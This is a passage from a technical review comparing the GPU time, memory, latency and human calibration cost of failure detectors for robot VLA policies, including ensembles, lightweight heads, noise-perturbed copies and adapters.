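| GU, two policies | 44.6 | 13.8 |
| Action head | 12.0 | 8.9 |
| Context head | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Retraining the second policy took 34.8 of VFD's 43.8 minutes, and scoring possible demonstrations took the other 9.0. Fifteen rounds took about 11 GPU-hours and the second policy's initial training took another four, so the ensemble used about 15 GPU-hours, compared with 15 GPU-minutes for the context head. The robot's own policy took about 37 minutes per round, or roughly 13 GPU-hours in total if its initial training also took four. The ensemble more than doubled the total GPU time, while the context head added about 2%.

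The 50-fold difference in scoring time is less useful for predicting how quickly a robot would react at work. VFD took 4.7 seconds per scene here, far more than the 89 ms it took on the real arm. Keller and colleagues used the full score, which follows both policies' paths through all ten steps, and ran it on older GPUs.

The context head should still be the fastest option during a run, because it uses embeddings that the policy computes anyway. The action head is slower because it repeats nine of the ten generation steps. At 14 ms per step, that would add about 126 ms on the GPU that Römer and colleagues used, more than two-member VFD adds. Engineers could probably avoid most of this delay by generating the head's fixed-noise chunk in the same batch as the real one, since both use the same weights.

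Kernel variance stores a matrix of similarities between every pair of examples, so memory grows with the square of the number of examples and setup time with the cube. At four bytes per entry, 1,500 examples need 9 MB, 10,000 need 400 MB, and 100,000 would need 40 GB. Setup for 100,000 would also take about 1,000 times as long as for 10,000. Keller and colleagues reached about 10,000 by storing every tenth frame of 379 demonstrations, so that the heads could also score scenes in the middle of a run. For larger collections, they suggest approximations that keep a smaller set of representative points, but they did not test how these affect accuracy. The matrix does not grow with the policy, so the head's advantage over a second policy increases with policy size.

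### Other detectors that use one policy

VLA-FAIL, which combines a Mahalanobis distance with a check on how consistent successive plans are, also adds very little delay or memory use. On an RTX 5090, Seligmann and colleagues found that it raised the time per decision from 136 to 139 ms for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 ms for π0.5, and raised memory use by 0.1% and 0.4% respectively. The added delay was small because the GPU extracted the features for the distance while generating the actions. π0.5 is faster than X-VLA despite having four times as many weights, so the number of weights is a good guide to memory use but not to delay.

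Setting up the distance took about 70 minutes for one task, nearly all of it spent passing the training data through the policy. Using random network distillation (RND) instead raised the time to 153 minutes, and using logpZO raised it to 183, because each method has to train its own network. The setup is needed only once unless the policy changes.

Detectors that draw many actions from one policy need no extra training of the policy and no second copy of it, but they can be slow. Seligmann and colleagues tested ACE, STAC and a third detector, Diff, which applies the policy's training loss to its own planned actions. Diff originally used 512 samples, which they found far too slow for a VLA, so they gave each detector 32. Even then, none could run in real time with these VLAs, and they computed the scores afterwards on recorded runs. This measures how well a score separates successes from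 failures, but not how the runs would have gone if the robot had waited for the score.

### Cheaper substitutes for a full ensemble

Ensemble members can share the part of the network that processes images and text, and have separate parts that generate actions. In SmolVLA, the shared part would have 460 million weights and each separate part 97 million. Four members would need 1.7 GB instead of 4.4 GB, and each extra member would avoid the 25 ms of observation processing. But all members would receive the same features, so if the shared part represents a moved plate in the same way as one in its usual place, the move can't make the members disagree.

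Instead of training a second policy, Römer and colleagues copied the first and added random noise to its weights. Adding noise only to the action-generating part increased the total time by just 8%, but balanced accuracy reached at most 0.62. Adding noise to both parts raised it to 0.68, which suggests that detection works better when the two policies differ in both parts. Separately trained action-generating parts might do better than noisy copies, since Sedlmeier and colleagues' ensemble with shared hidden layers worked in a simple game.

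Adapters reduce memory without giving every member the same image features. An adapter is a small trainable correction to a large weight matrix whose original values stay fixed. A common form is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W_m = W + A_m B_m^\top$$

If $W$ has 2,048 rows and 16,384 columns, it contains 33.6 million numbers. With 64 columns each, $A_m$ and $B_m$ together contain 1.2 million, or 3.5% as many. Adapters save much more memory than time, because training one still requires running the whole network on every batch, and each member still needs its own pass at run time. All members stay close to one pretrained policy and may share its mistakes. Lee and Har note that researchers have studied such low-rank methods for language models, but hardly at all for VLAs with continuous actions.

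Lee and Har made their altered copies by filling the two thin matrices with random numbers, which needs no training. Averaged over 12 groups of simulated tasks, the AUROC for failure was 0.852 with one altered copy and 0.866 with four, so three more passes per decision improved detection very little. Lee and Har acknowledge that these passes slow the robot down, and they evaluated their real arm on recorded inputs.

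The strength of the noise needs careful tuning. On the real arm, AUROC was 0.75 at a strength of 0.1 and 0.40, worse than guessing, at 0.3. In simulation, the best strength for the same type of policy was 0.6. In Römer and colleagues' test, balanced accuracy also fell below 0.46 at the highest noise setting for the image-and-text part. Separately trained members differ in ways that still fit the data, whereas random noise does not depend on what the demonstrations did not determine.

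Dropout needs no extra weights, but Lee and Har point out that it is hard to apply to VLAs pretrained without it, because the network never learned to work with some units switched off. Adding noise to a layer's outputs also leaves the weights unchanged, so a GPU could process all the variants as one batch. Engineers would have to find a noise strength that reveals uncertainty without disrupting the policy, as they would when adding noise to the weights.

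Some approximations take longer than training the ensemble they replace. For SmolVLA, a last-layer Laplace approximation took about five hours per training round on one GPU, while fine-tuning a second ensemble member took 30 minutes. The Laplace approximation also gave worse scores.

A controller that uses only a novelty estimator needs no second policy, but it loses the comparison of actions that lets an ensemble ignore harmless changes. A compromise is to run a fast novelty estimator at every decision and the ensemble only when the novelty score is high. This would reduce the average computing time in familiar scenes. But the decisions that use the ensemble would be no faster, and those are the ones where something may be wrong. The ensemble would also never check a scene that the novelty estimator wrongly rated as familiar.

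Engineers can also compute the score only at every other decision. This halves the average computation per decision, but on an arm that decides once per second it can delay an alarm by another second.

### The cost of calibration runs

GPU-hours don't include the time people spend at the robot. Every detector here needs successful runs to set its threshold, and someone usually has to put the objects back after each run. A false-alarm limit of 1% requires 99 successes, which takes about 124 attempts if the policy succeeds 80% of the time. At one minute per attempt, including the reset, that is about two hours per task, or 20 hours for ten tasks. This is more than the 15 GPU-hours that Keller and colleagues' ensemble used, and an hour of someone's time usually costs far more than a GPU-hour.

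A detector that needs no training may still need more robot runs than one that does. On their real arm, Lee and Har used 20 successful runs to set each detector's threshold. RND needed another 20 successful runs for training, for a total of 40. The altered copies needed no training runs, but the researchers used 30 further runs to choose the strength of the noise, for a total of 50. Ten of those 30 were failed runs, which are the most likely to damage something.

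Retraining the policy changes its embeddings and actions, so the detector's old threshold may no longer be right. A team that updates its policy every week could spend more time on calibration than on any other task described in this section. It can reduce this work by saving the detector's scores from successful runs during ordinary supervised use, as long as those runs come from the current version of the policy.
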